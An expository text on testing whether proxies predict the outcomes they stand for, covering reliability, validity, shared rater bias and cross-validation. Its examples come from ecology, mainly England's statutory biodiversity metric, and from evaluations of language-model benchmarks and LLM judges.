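| 1% | 9 | 99 | 0.08 |

Validation studies often include a far higher proportion of events than users will meet in practice, because investigators try to collect similar numbers of cases with and without the event. In the acid-water data, 60 per cent of the waters had an episode, and 41 of the 47 warnings were correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 87 per cent. Murtaugh calculates that the same proxy and cutoff would have a PPV of 53 per cent in a region where only 20 per cent of waters have episodes.

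Reducing a measured quantity to yes or no also discards information, because a lake just over the threshold counts the same as one far beyond it. Murtaugh recommends regression, as in the beech study, when the aim is to estimate the quantity itself.

### Testing on new cases

An equation usually fits the data used to derive it better than it fits other data, because fitting also picks up chance features of the sample. The standard remedy is cross-validation, in which researchers fit the equation to some of the cases, predict the rest, and repeat until they have predicted every case. The R² values in the beech study measure how well the equations fit the same 59 samples that the researchers used to derive them. Foest and colleagues advise recalibrating with local measurements before converting counts elsewhere, since the relation may vary with the species, the site and possibly the observer.

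Cross-validation overestimates how well a model predicts new cases if the cases left out are closely related to those that remain. Neighbouring plots share soil, weather and history, so predicting one from another is easier than predicting a plot in a new area. *Drone-based geospatial prediction modeling identifies Fasciola hepatica infection risk* tested models of liver fluke infection in highland Peru under both ordinary cross-validation and spatial cross-validation, which takes account of the similarity between nearby locations. For one model of human infection, switching from ordinary to spatial cross-validation lowered accuracy from 0.89 to 0.73 and raised the share of negative cases wrongly classed as positive from 12 to 28 per cent, while sensitivity stayed at 0.99.

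Researchers choose the distance between training and test cases to suit their data. *LiDAR-based reference aboveground biomass maps for tropical forests* excluded training plots within 100 metres of each test plot. *Global patterns of vascular plant alpha diversity* divided the world into blocks 2,320 kilometres across, because that was the average distance over which its environmental predictors remained similar.

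AI models can also be related, since developers often make several versions from one base model. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports median correlations between related models of 0.68 to 0.78 in three collections of model families. In the extreme case where all five models in each of 12 families behave identically, the 60 models provide only 12 independent cases, and a standard error that assumes 60 would be less than half the correct size. Evaluators can reduce the problem by holding out a whole family or developer at a time. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) holds out one laboratory at a time, although only four laboratories had enough models.

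### Other ways a test can mislead

**Restricted range.** Like the intraclass correlation, an ordinary correlation falls when the cases are similar to one another. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, and the correlation is r in the full population, then in a group selected on the proxy it is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where u is the standard deviation of the proxy in the group divided by its standard deviation in the population. A correlation of 0.80 drops to 0.55 when u is one half and to 0.32 when u is one quarter, even though the equation linking proxy and outcome has not changed. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, observed the same pattern when they compared rankings from more than 40 benchmarks. Pairs of benchmarks often agreed well across a wide range of models but poorly about the top few. A buyer choosing among the top few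 therefore needs the correlation for that group.

Testing a proxy on few cases gives an imprecise result. When the true rank correlation is zero, its standard error is about 1/√(n − 1) for n cases. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives this as 0.27 for 15 models, so a correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance. Perlitz and colleagues found that the correlation between the same two benchmarks ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included, and they recommend using at least ten models. When the outcome is yes-or-no, the test needs enough cases of each kind. In another of Murtaugh's examples, satellite images correctly flagged 10 of 12 ocean zones with high pigment levels. The sensitivity is 0.83, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 0.98.

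The number of outcomes matters as much as the number of models. *RehearsalBench* reports a correlation of 0.92, but when Siddiqui and Perera resampled the 33 real changes, the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.50 to 0.92. Leaving out the two changes that came from a single US bank lowered the correlation to 0.73.

If the outcome includes the proxy, or the same people or scoring rule produce both, some of the correlation is guaranteed. Siddiqui and Perera scored the simulated and the real forecasts with similar rules that reward a model for stating its uncertainty well. Models whose ranges contained the right answer more often in the simulation also tended to do so for the real changes (ρ = 0.78). The match between the two rankings may therefore partly reflect how well models judge uncertainty rather than how well they predict the size of an effect.

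A related problem arises when developers choose test questions by trying them on models that they will later rank. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language test, kept questions that a panel of models from five companies had answered incorrectly, which could unfairly lower the scores of those companies' other models. Its developers checked for this bias by rescoring each company's models on questions chosen without that company's panel model. The bias was negligible for OpenAI and Google, but the developers still advise caution about the scores of panel models and related models.

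Random error in the outcome weakens its relation with the proxy, just as random error in the proxy does. The attenuation formula estimates by how much from the reliability of the two measures. The beech quadrats covered only 0.2 to 3 per cent of the ground under each crown, and seeds fall in patches, so some of the scatter behind the R² of 0.74 must come from the quadrats rather than the timed counts. Foest and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which of the two methods comes closer to a tree's true crop.

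### Does the proxy add anything?

A proxy can predict an outcome and still be of little use if information people already have predicts it just as well. Incremental validity is how much a proxy improves prediction beyond the information already available. For example, an acorn count might correlate with next year's squirrel numbers, but a manager who already has this year's squirrel numbers needs to know whether adding the acorn count improves the forecast.

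The question is pressing for AI benchmarks because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between the benchmarks it studied. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. Almost any new test will therefore predict almost any outcome to some extent, because both reflect general ability.

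In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave 55 language models creativity tests designed for people and compared the scores with the models' results on creative-writing benchmarks. They then used MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, to predict each writing score, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and correlated the creativity test scores with the remainder, a method called semi-partial correlation.

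In the Remote Associates Test, the test-taker names a word that links three others, such as "ice" for "cream", "skate" and "water". Its correlations with the three writing benchmarks were 0.62, 0.44 and 0.51, all statistically significant. After the adjustment they were between 0.08 and 0.28, and none was significant. In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker names ten nouns as different from each other as possible. Its correlations were 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61 before the adjustment and 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68 after it, all significant. The Divergent Association Task therefore adds some information about writing beyond a general knowledge score, which the Remote Associates Test mostly duplicates.

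Siddiqui and Perera checked, for each pair of models, whether the benchmark picked the one that forecast the real changes better. It did so for 89 per cent of pairs, compared with 67 per cent for the models' prices and 60 per cent for a popular leaderboard based on users' votes. Guessing would get 50 per cent.

### Differences between cases and change within one

Most validation studies compare different cases, but people often use a proxy to follow one case over time. Evidence from comparisons between cases does not automatically support that use. Large trees tend to have both higher seed counts and bigger crops than small trees, so the count could correlate well with the crop across a forest even if it missed most year-to-year changes in any one tree. To test whether a proxy tracks change, investigators must measure both the proxy and the outcome repeatedly on the same cases and compare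 the changes.

Flattening can distort a record of change even when it preserves the order of the years. Foest and colleagues converted decades of timed counts from English beeches into estimated seed densities, then calculated each tree's pattern of good and bad years from both the counts and the estimates. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.94 for how closely a tree's seed production rose and fell with its neighbours', but only 0.55 for the proportion of years that counted as high-seed years. The conversion also gives about 18 seeds per square metre when the timed count is zero, which hides complete crop failures. The comparison shows how much the choice of scale matters, but the researchers had quadrat counts for only two of the years, so they could not determine which version is right.

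A proxy and an outcome can move in opposite directions. Schapiro and colleagues compared five language models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The average score on the Divergent Association Task rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the average number of different words a model used over 40 attempts fell from 296 to 97. Each list had become more varied, but the models were giving much the same list every time. A developer who used the score to track the variety of a model's output would have recorded an improvement even though variety across attempts had fallen.

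## Why does consistency not establish validity?

Raters can agree because they all make the same mistake, such as overlooking green acorns. A simple model shows how much reliability and validity can differ when this happens.

### A score in three parts

Suppose several raters score the same items. Rater j's score for item i is

x_ij = t_i + b_i + e_ij

where t_i is the part that tracks the outcome, b_i is the shared bias, and e_ij is noise that affects only that rater's score for that item. The model behind the intraclass correlation combines t_i and b_i in a single term, r_i, the item's "true value". In that model, the true value means whatever raters would record on average, which can include an error that they all make.

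The three-part model assumes that the noise averages to zero, has the same variance for every rater, and is unrelated to t and b. It also assumes that one rater's noise is independent of another's and, for now, that the outcome measurement contains no error. The first two parts are uncorrelated by definition, because t is the best straight-line prediction of the raters' common score from the outcome, and b is what remains. If σ_t², σ_b² and σ_e² are the variances of the three parts, then

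reliability = (σ_t² + σ_b²) / (σ_t² + σ_b² + σ_e²)

correlation with outcome = √(σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_b² + σ_e²))

The reliability is also the correlation between two raters' scores, which share both t and b, whereas a score and the outcome share only t.

An investigator can estimate the sum of σ_t² and σ_b² from agreement alone, but not the size of each. A proxy with a reliability of 0.9 and no shared bias would correlate at 0.95 with the outcome. If shared bias accounted for all of that reliability, the raters would agree just as well, but the correlation with the outcome would be zero.

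Two less extreme proxies differ in what makes up the variance in a single rater's scores. For proxy A, 0.2 of the variance comes from the part that tracks the outcome, 0.7 from shared bias and 0.1 from noise. For proxy B, 0.5 comes from the part that tracks the outcome, none from shared bias and 0.5 from noise. The table shows the effect of averaging several raters' scores.

| Raters averaged | A: reliability | A: correlation with outcome | B: reliability | B: correlation with outcome |
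|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An investigator who tested only agreement would choose proxy A, but a single rater using B predicts the outcome better than any number of raters using A. Averaging across raters reduces noise, which is B's only problem, but does not reduce the bias that raters using A share.

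Some shared errors don't change a ranking, for instance if all observers see exactly half the acorns on every tree. Shared errors lower the proxy's correlation with the outcome when they vary from item to item for reasons unrelated to that outcome, such as the colour of the acorns.

Few studies measure how much error raters share. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, then compared the results with real surveys. About 58 per cent of the variance in the errors was common to all six models. Disagreement between the models helped somewhat to identify bad estimates of how many people in a country would choose an answer (area under the ROC curve 0.71). It worked better for estimates of the difference between two countries (0.87), because much of the shared error was the same in every country and cancelled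 when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's estimate from another's.

Zerhoudi also estimated the shared error for each question from seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error for those five countries fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but the disagreement between models did not change, so measuring disagreement alone would not have revealed the improvement.

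### How reliability limits validity

Reliability still matters, because noise puts a ceiling on validity. Let X be a proxy score and Y a measurement of the outcome, each containing noise. If the two sets of noise are independent, they do not change the covariance of X and Y on average, but they do increase both variances. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so it shrinks:

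r_XY = r* × √(ρ_X × ρ_Y)

Here r* is the correlation without noise, and ρ_X and ρ_Y are the two reliabilities. Since r* cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed √(ρ_X × ρ_Y). This limit is called the attenuation bound.

With a perfectly measured outcome, the bound is 0.95 for a single rater using proxy A and 0.71 for one using proxy B. B reaches its bound, but A falls far short because of shared bias. If the outcome measurement had a reliability of only 0.6, B's bound would drop to 0.55. Reliability is therefore necessary, because a score that is all noise cannot predict anything and a partly noisy score can predict only up to the bound, but it does not guarantee any minimum level of validity.

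In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed estimating r* by dividing the observed correlation by √(ρ_X × ρ_Y). For proxy A this gives 0.45 / 0.95, or 0.47, the same value that averaging an unlimited number of raters would give. Neither the correction nor averaging can remove shared bias.

Spearman's formula for correcting a correlation for measurement error can give impossible values when the reliabilities are low and poorly estimated. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared two measures of how hard images are for a model to learn, using about 500 images in each of 100 classes. In 70 of the classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then using cautious upper estimates of the reliabilities in the formula.

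The two measurements should also be independent. Li and Ni found that when both came from the same training run, the errors in the two had a correlation of 0.28, which inflated the observed relation.

### Why low agreement need not condemn an average

Averaging k raters with independent noise divides the noise variance by k. If one rater's reliability is ρ₁, the reliability of the average is

ρ_k = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

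The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average across raters. For four raters using proxy B, each with a reliability of 0.5, it gives 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.80. The attenuation bound depends on the reliability of the score people use, so if they use an average, they should calculate the bound from the reliability of that average rather than that of one rater.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports that two people who rated the same photograph for safety differed by 1.17 points on average, and that the estimated reliability of one rating was only 0.138. The highest correlation that a perfect predictor could achieve with a single rating is therefore about 0.37. It would be 0.78 with the average of ten ratings and 0.87 with the average of twenty.

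This ceiling concerns agreement with people's average impression. More ratings would help predict where pedestrians get hurt only to the extent that streets that look dangerous are dangerous. The Spearman-Brown formula counts any misconception the raters share as signal, just as it gives four raters using proxy A a reliability of 0.97.

### Where shared bias comes from

Raters who learned from the same material may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared a developer or architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent,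 below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions.

If n raters' errors have an average correlation of ρ̄, the effective number of independent raters is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to ten LLM judges, made from five models with two sets of instructions each. The judges picked which of two answers was better in 1,133 cases with a trusted label. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones for estimating an average error rate. Judges from different companies can also make correlated errors. Three judges with higher accuracy, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had an average error correlation of 0.56 on a smaller set of cases, so they were worth only 1.4 independent ones.

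Instructions can also create shared bias if they reward a visible feature instead of the quality that matters. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an attempt to measure how often AI agents working in a team asserted falsehoods. The scoring rule counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake could be marked down for repeating it. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored their labels in the same way. A better judge would not have fixed the error, because it came from the question the judges were asked.

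When raters copy one another, they share the same errors, so their agreement can rise without their scores becoming more valid. Suppose a second rater using proxy B repeats the first rater's scores. Their agreement rises from 0.5 to 1, but the correlation with the outcome stays at 0.71, and averaging their scores doesn't raise it. If the two had worked separately, their averaged scores would have had a correlation of 0.82. Discussion can have a milder version of this effect, so investigators should record each person's score before the raters confer.

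Acoustic indices, which ecologists calculate from sound recordings using deterministic formulas, always give the same result for the same recording, whether or not that result reflects anything about wildlife. Similarly, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that an LLM judge would have perfect reliability between runs if it always preferred the first answer it read.

Even a single rater's errors can look like consistency if they form a pattern. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had a language model mark 180 short science answers, constructed so that the correct marks were known, against ten-point checklists. The model got 4.7 per cent of the marks wrong, yet a standard measure of how consistently the ten checklist points rank the answers was 0.52 for both the model's marks and the correct ones. When Zhu added errors at the same rates but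 scattered them at random, the measure averaged 0.47. The model's errors clustered in particular answers and questions, which raised the measure.

### The attenuation paradox

Making a measure more consistent can lower its validity. Test theorists call this the attenuation paradox, a name the psychologist Jane Loevinger gave it in 1954.

Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017) showed in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* that selecting questions for consistency can produce a different set from selecting them for predictive validity. They used 242 patients' answers to ten questions about depression. They first chose the five questions that maximised Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability that rises when answers to different questions are highly correlated. They then chose the five whose total score correlated most strongly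 with a diagnosis from a clinical interview. Only one question appeared in both sets.

| Aim when choosing questions | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Prediction | 0.63 | 0.40 |

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose five questions have equal variances, each has a correlation of 0.25 with the outcome, and the average correlation between questions is r̄. The correlation of the total score with the outcome is then

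5 × 0.25 / √(5 + 20r̄)

Lowering r̄ from 0.45 to 0.25 raises the result from 0.33 to 0.40 and lowers alpha from 0.80 to 0.63. These round numbers reproduce the results in the table. More varied questions each add information, while questions with heavy overlap repeat it. The set that Smits and colleagues chose for prediction even included the question with the weakest correlation with the diagnosis, at 0.13.

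The questions were chosen and the correlations calculated using the same patients, so the advantage might be smaller for new patients. The paradox also does not violate the attenuation bound, because alpha is usually lower than the true reliability, and the gap grows when questions measure different things. A questionnaire can therefore have a low alpha and still be reliable enough to predict well.

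Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, describe how choosing highly correlated questions narrows a test to only part of its subject. The same could happen to a field survey. Suppose observers agree about canopy cover but often differ about the amount of dead wood, which many beetles need. Removing dead wood from the form would improve agreement but could make the score worse at predicting beetle numbers.

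The paradox can also arise when all the questions measure the same thing. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) recounts an argument that Ledyard Tucker made in 1946. If all the questions were equally difficult and perfectly correlated, anyone who got one right would get them all right. Everyone would score either zero or full marks, so the test could not distinguish between people with the same score.

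It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Lord (1954) argued in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure for studying the paradox, because the relation between score and ability is curved. With a suitable measure, the paradox still occurred but over a smaller range, and he thought people greatly exaggerated its extent in real tests. According to Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Tucker himself thought it safer for questions to be too reliable than not reliable enough. The depression example is a reason to check how removing an inconsistent item would affect prediction, but it does not justify seeking inconsistency.

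### When agreement is evidence of truth

If experts work separately and have different reasons for making mistakes, they are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer, so their agreement is some evidence that they are right. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, is a mathematical version of this argument for yes/no questions. If every voter is more likely than not to be right, and all vote independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows.

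Suppose three surveyors independently classify sites as good or poor, the two kinds are equally common, and each surveyor classifies 70 per cent of each kind correctly. All three will be right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so when they agree unanimously, they are right about 93 per cent of the time. If two of them had copied the third, all three would always agree but would be right only 70 per cent of the time.

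Real panels can fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Individual models were right about 68 per cent of the time on average. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent that Kohli calculates for independent judges. Unanimity was informative, partly because models tend to agree on easy questions, but much less so than nine independent votes would have been. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may have been defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

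In *The level of agreement among experts applying best professional judgment*, Weisberg, Thompson and colleagues (2008) asked nine specialists in seabed animals, with an average of 32 years' experience, to rank 35 sites in California from best to worst condition. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.91. Weisberg and colleagues conclude that expert consensus could serve as a benchmark for testing numerical indices, especially at moderately disturbed sites. Investigators had usually tested indices on extreme sites, where the right answer is easier to establish but the test is less demanding.

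The experts came from universities, local government, consulting firms and a research organisation, so simple copying is unlikely to explain their agreement. However, they all received the same data and all used the number of species as a criterion. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with the number of species but only −0.27 with chemical contamination, on which they had no data. The weak correlation with contamination does not prove them wrong, because low oxygen and other stresses also harm seabed animals. But their agreement cannot show whether their shared criteria are good. It supports using the consensus to check whether an index reproduces expert judgement, but gives weaker support for treating that judgement as the true condition of the seabed.

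Raters' errors can be partly independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.77 would be equivalent to 1.3. Investigators need some cases with known answers to estimate these correlations, because raters can agree by being correct as well as by sharing errors.

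Adding a different method is often more useful than adding another rater. The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends measuring each quality in at least two formats for this reason. Observers counting acorns in a canopy may all miss the green ones, while seed traps miss acorns that squirrels carry off. If the counts and the traps both indicate a heavy crop, neither error easily explains the match.

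## What did ecologists find when they tested proxies in both ways?

Most new developments in England must deliver a 10 per cent gain in biodiversity, which developers calculate with a proxy called the statutory biodiversity metric. This requirement, called biodiversity net gain, took effect in February 2024. According to *Biodiversity net gain* (2026), guidance from Defra, the UK government's environment department, it has also applied since 2 November 2026 to new applications for nationally significant infrastructure projects, such as major roads and power stations. Researchers have tested how accurately ecologists score the metric and whether the scores track wildlife.

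Saudi Arabia, the Netherlands and India are introducing similar policies, according to *England's statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons in ensuring metrics for nature markets* (Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues, 2025).

### How the English metric works

An ecologist divides the site into parcels, each containing one type of habitat in similar condition throughout. The value of a parcel, in biodiversity units, is

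units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024) gives these values for habitats measured by area. Hedgerows and watercourses have separate calculations based on length.

| Factor | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Size of the parcel | Hectares |
| Distinctiveness | How rich in species, rare and protected the habitat type is | 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 |
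| Condition | State of the parcel compared with the best state for its type | 1 (poor), 2 (moderate) or 3 (good), with 1.5 and 2.5 for cases in between |
| Strategic significance | Whether the location is a local priority for nature | 1, 1.10 or 1.15 |

For example, two hectares of "other neutral grassland" (distinctiveness 4) in moderate condition (2), outside any priority area (1), are worth 2 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 16 units. A developer who builds over them has to provide at least 17.6 units by creating or improving habitats on the site, buying units from another landowner or, as a last resort, buying credits from the government. New or improved habitats count for fewer units to allow for the risk of failure and the years they need to reach their target condition. Units from other sites may be reduced further for distance.

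PAS, the Planning Advisory Service for local authorities, describes the figure for the finished development as the projected value of its habitats. Developers must then maintain any significant gains for at least 30 years.

Of the factors, condition depends most on the ecologist's judgement. The calculation tool assigns distinctiveness automatically from the habitat type, but the ecologist checks each parcel against a list of criteria, and the number it meets determines its condition class. Moving a parcel from poor to moderate doubles its units, and moving it from poor to good triples them. Both increases are far larger than the 10 per cent gain the law requires.

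Identifying the habitat can also be difficult. Ecologists told Salamanca Leon and colleagues that they struggled to distinguish other neutral grassland in poor condition from modified grassland in good condition. The first is worth 4 × 1 = 4 units per hectare and the second 2 × 3 = 6, so mistaking the first for the second raises the value by a half, and the reverse mistake lowers it by a third.

### Do ecologists score condition correctly?

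Salamanca Leon and colleagues ran an online test between August 2024 and April 2025. The 155 ecologists in the analysis did net gain assessments or were likely to do them, and 71 per cent worked as consultants. Each saw photographs and videos of four habitats: mixed scrub, other neutral grassland, modified grassland and deciduous woodland. The researchers randomly assigned each ecologist an example of each habitat in either good or poor condition. The ecologists then answered questions based on the official criteria, and their answers determined the condition class.

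The researchers compared the results with the assessments of an ecologist with 18 years' experience, who had chosen the examples. Other experts checked these assessments. The test therefore measured accuracy against an expert answer as well as agreement between ecologists. The experts disagreed about the scrub that was meant to be in good condition, so the researchers accepted either "good" or "moderate" as correct.

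For the two grasslands and the woodland, ecologists were much more likely to classify the poor example correctly than the good one. Even if "moderate" also counted as correct for the good examples, the estimated chance of a correct answer was only 53 per cent for neutral grassland and 74 per cent for modified grassland. About 47 per cent of assessments would therefore class the good neutral grassland as poor, two classes too low on a three-class scale.

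The results for one criterion show why testing only whether the ecologists agreed with one another could have been misleading. The expert judged that the neutral grassland in good condition met criterion F, but only 8 per cent of the ecologists answered yes. Some of the others may have answered "don't know", but if most answered no, the ecologists agreed closely with one another and disagreed with the expert. They may have shared a misunderstanding, the images may not have shown the relevant feature clearly, or the expert may have been wrong. The data do not show which explanation is correct.

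Ecologists judged the sites from pictures, which is an important limitation. They gave 89 per cent of their "don't know" answers because they thought the pictures were inadequate or that they needed to visit the site. The main analysis excluded any assessment with a "don't know" answer. Salamanca Leon and colleagues acknowledge that ecologists might agree more closely in the field.

The test also had many raters but only eight sets of images, one for each combination of habitat and condition. The result for neutral grassland in good condition could therefore depend heavily on the particular field shown. More ecologists would give a more precise estimate of how people score those eight sets, but only more sites would show how well they score neutral grassland in general.

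Ecologists with more years of experience, a graduate degree or relevant training were not significantly more accurate. However, the analysis recorded only the types of training people had received, not its quality. In interviews with 21 people, mostly consultants, participants stressed the value of field experience and good training. They also described having too little time on site and surveys taking place outside the best season. In *Condition Assessment Variability in England's Biodiversity Net Gain*, a conference abstract about the same test, Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues (2026) argue that metrics should be rigorously tested before governments make them mandatory.

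### How scoring errors become apparent gains

Random errors might seem harmless if they are as likely to raise a site's later score as its earlier one. Percentage changes do not work that way. Suppose ecologists survey a parcel before a development and again years later, and it is in good condition both times. The other three factors stay the same and cancel out, so the apparent gain, called uplift, depends only on the two condition scores, C₁ and C₂:

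uplift = C₂ / C₁ − 1

If the errors in the two surveys are independent, the average uplift over many such parcels is

E[C₂] × E[1/C₁] − 1

where E stands for an average. Suppose each survey has a 0.5 chance of scoring the parcel good (3), a 0.25 chance of scoring it moderate (2) and a 0.25 chance of scoring it poor (1). The average score is 2.25, and the average of 1/C₁ is 0.542. Their product is 1.22, so the parcels appear to improve by 22 per cent on average although nothing has changed.

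The table shows the apparent uplift for each pair of scores.

| Earlier score | Later score: good | Later score: moderate | Later score: poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | −33% | −67% |
| Moderate | +50% | 0% | −50% |
| Poor | +200% | +100% | 0% |

"Poor, then good" is as likely as "good, then poor", but the first shows a gain of 200 per cent and the second a loss of 67 per cent, so the average change is positive. The next table applies the same error rates to parcels that really change. Each survey is right half the time, off by one class a quarter of the time, and off by two classes a quarter of the time.

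| True condition | True uplift | Average apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Stays good | 0% | +22% |
| Stays poor | 0% | +24% |
| Poor to good | +200% | +59% |
| Good to poor | −67% | −5% |

Errors this common would hide most of a real improvement and nearly all of a real decline. Salamanca Leon and colleagues simulated 10,000 parcels in each of the same four situations, using error rates from their online test. Parcels that stayed poor showed an average uplift below 10 per cent, because ecologists usually scored them correctly. Parcels of both grassland types that stayed good could show an average uplift above 10 per cent.

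A rough calculation supports the grassland result. If 47 per cent of surveys score good neutral grassland as poor, the average uplift is 12 to 33 per cent, depending on how the remaining surveys divide between moderate and good. For modified grassland, with 26 per cent scored as poor, the uplift is roughly 10 to 26 per cent.

These figures average the percentage change in each parcel, whereas the legal requirement applies to a development's total units of each type. The bias is much smaller in a total, because high baseline scores for some parcels offset low scores for others. With the error rates in the 22 per cent example, the expected uplift for ten parcels of equal size and distinctiveness is only about 1.4 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. But if one ecologist scores every parcel too harshly in the first survey and another does not in the second, the whole site appears to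 improve.

The simulation also assumes that each survey's errors are independent of the previous survey's. That is reasonable if different ecologists visit, perhaps decades apart. But if the same person returns and misreads the same criterion, the error appears in both scores and cancels out of the difference between them. A shared error can therefore do less harm than noise when measuring change in a single parcel.

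An error in scoring a habitat's condition does not cancel when a developer destroys that habitat and replaces it with another elsewhere. One hectare of neutral grassland in good condition is worth 12 units, so the developer should provide at least 13.2. If an ecologist mistakenly scores the grassland as poor, the baseline falls to 4 units and the requirement to 4.4. Nobody can resurvey the original grassland after construction. The error saves the developer money, which creates an incentive problem in addition to the statistical one.

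### Assessors in the field

*How variation among field assessments can affect biodiversity offset outcomes* (Contos, Gorrod and colleagues, 2025) reports an Australian trial in which five assessors surveyed the same eight sites at about the same time. Surveying in person avoided the problem of judging habitats from photographs. The assessors followed the New South Wales method for calculating how much habitat a developer must provide to offset habitat lost.

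Assessors' field estimates varied a great deal, but the current biodiversity values calculated from them varied much less. The variation grew again when the method was used to predict future gains and calculate the area of offset required. On average, differences between assessors contributed 19 per cent variation in the credits for loss at a development site and 34 per cent in the credits for gain at an offset site.

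Errors can partly cancel when a formula combines several field measurements, which may explain why the current values varied less. Predicting a gain can instead increase the relative error, because a gain is the difference between two values. Suppose a site's current value is 50 and its predicted value is 60, each with an independent standard error of 5. The gain is 10 and its standard error is about 7, so an error of 10 per cent or less in each value becomes an error of about 70 per cent in the gain.

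Contos and colleagues also found systematic bias among observers for some features. Offset schemes need absolute agreement, not just consistency, because traded credits may come from sites that different people assessed. A generous assessor at the offset site and a strict one at the development site would make a loss look fully compensated when it was not.

The Australian trial measured how much assessors disagreed in the field but could not show which assessor was right. The English test had an expert answer for each example but relied on images. Both studies covered few places, so neither gives a reliable error rate for habitats in general.

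Weather, as well as differences between assessors, can make habitat assessments inconsistent. *Drought, Condition Assessments and What It Means for Your Biodiversity Net Gain Metric*, an August 2026 article by the consultancy Ecology by Design, warns that a drought can make an unchanged habitat look worse. More than 70 per cent of England was officially in drought by early August. Ecologists who surveyed a grassland on the same dry day would all make this error, so detecting it requires repeat surveys in different conditions.

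The formula has changed over time as well. *Apples and pears* (Ashdown, 2026) compares calculations for eight areas of new meadow in Bristol's parks. The calculated net gain for the same meadows ranged from under 1 per cent to nearly 61 per cent, depending on the version of the metric. Natural England, the government's nature adviser, had warned users not to compare units from different versions. Even so, the example shows how much a reported gain can depend on choices built into the proxy, however carefully ecologists survey the land.

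### Do the units track wildlife?

An ecologist could score a parcel of land correctly and still learn little about the animals living there. Marshall, Wade and colleagues (2024) tested how well such scores reflect biodiversity in *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity*. They visited 24 sites across England in 2022, calculated the metric's units for each, and compared them with records from long-term monitoring. They set area to one hectare and strategic significance to 1 throughout, so the comparison tested only distinctiveness multiplied by condition.

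The outcomes included the numbers of species, individuals and threatened species, how widespread the species were in Britain, and how their ranges or populations had changed. Habitats with more units did better on most of the plant measures, but none of the bird or butterfly measures correlated with units.

The relation with plants was fairly weak. Each additional unit per hectare was associated with about 1 per cent more plant species. Sites ranged from 2 to 24 units per hectare, so the difference between the lowest and highest scores corresponds to only about 24 per cent more species. A 10 per cent increase from 12 units would correspond to about 1 per cent more. Plants in higher-scoring habitats also tended to have slightly smaller ranges and to have declined more, which suggests that the metric partly reflects how well a habitat supports vulnerable species.

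Some of that relation came from how the study scored habitats. The plant records were often older than the site visits, and the two sometimes conflicted. When they did, Marshall and colleagues used the plant records to determine habitat type or condition, so that the units and the outcomes would describe the same period. This was sensible, but it made some scores depend partly on the plant data they were supposed to predict. Distinctiveness also takes species richness and rarity into account by definition.

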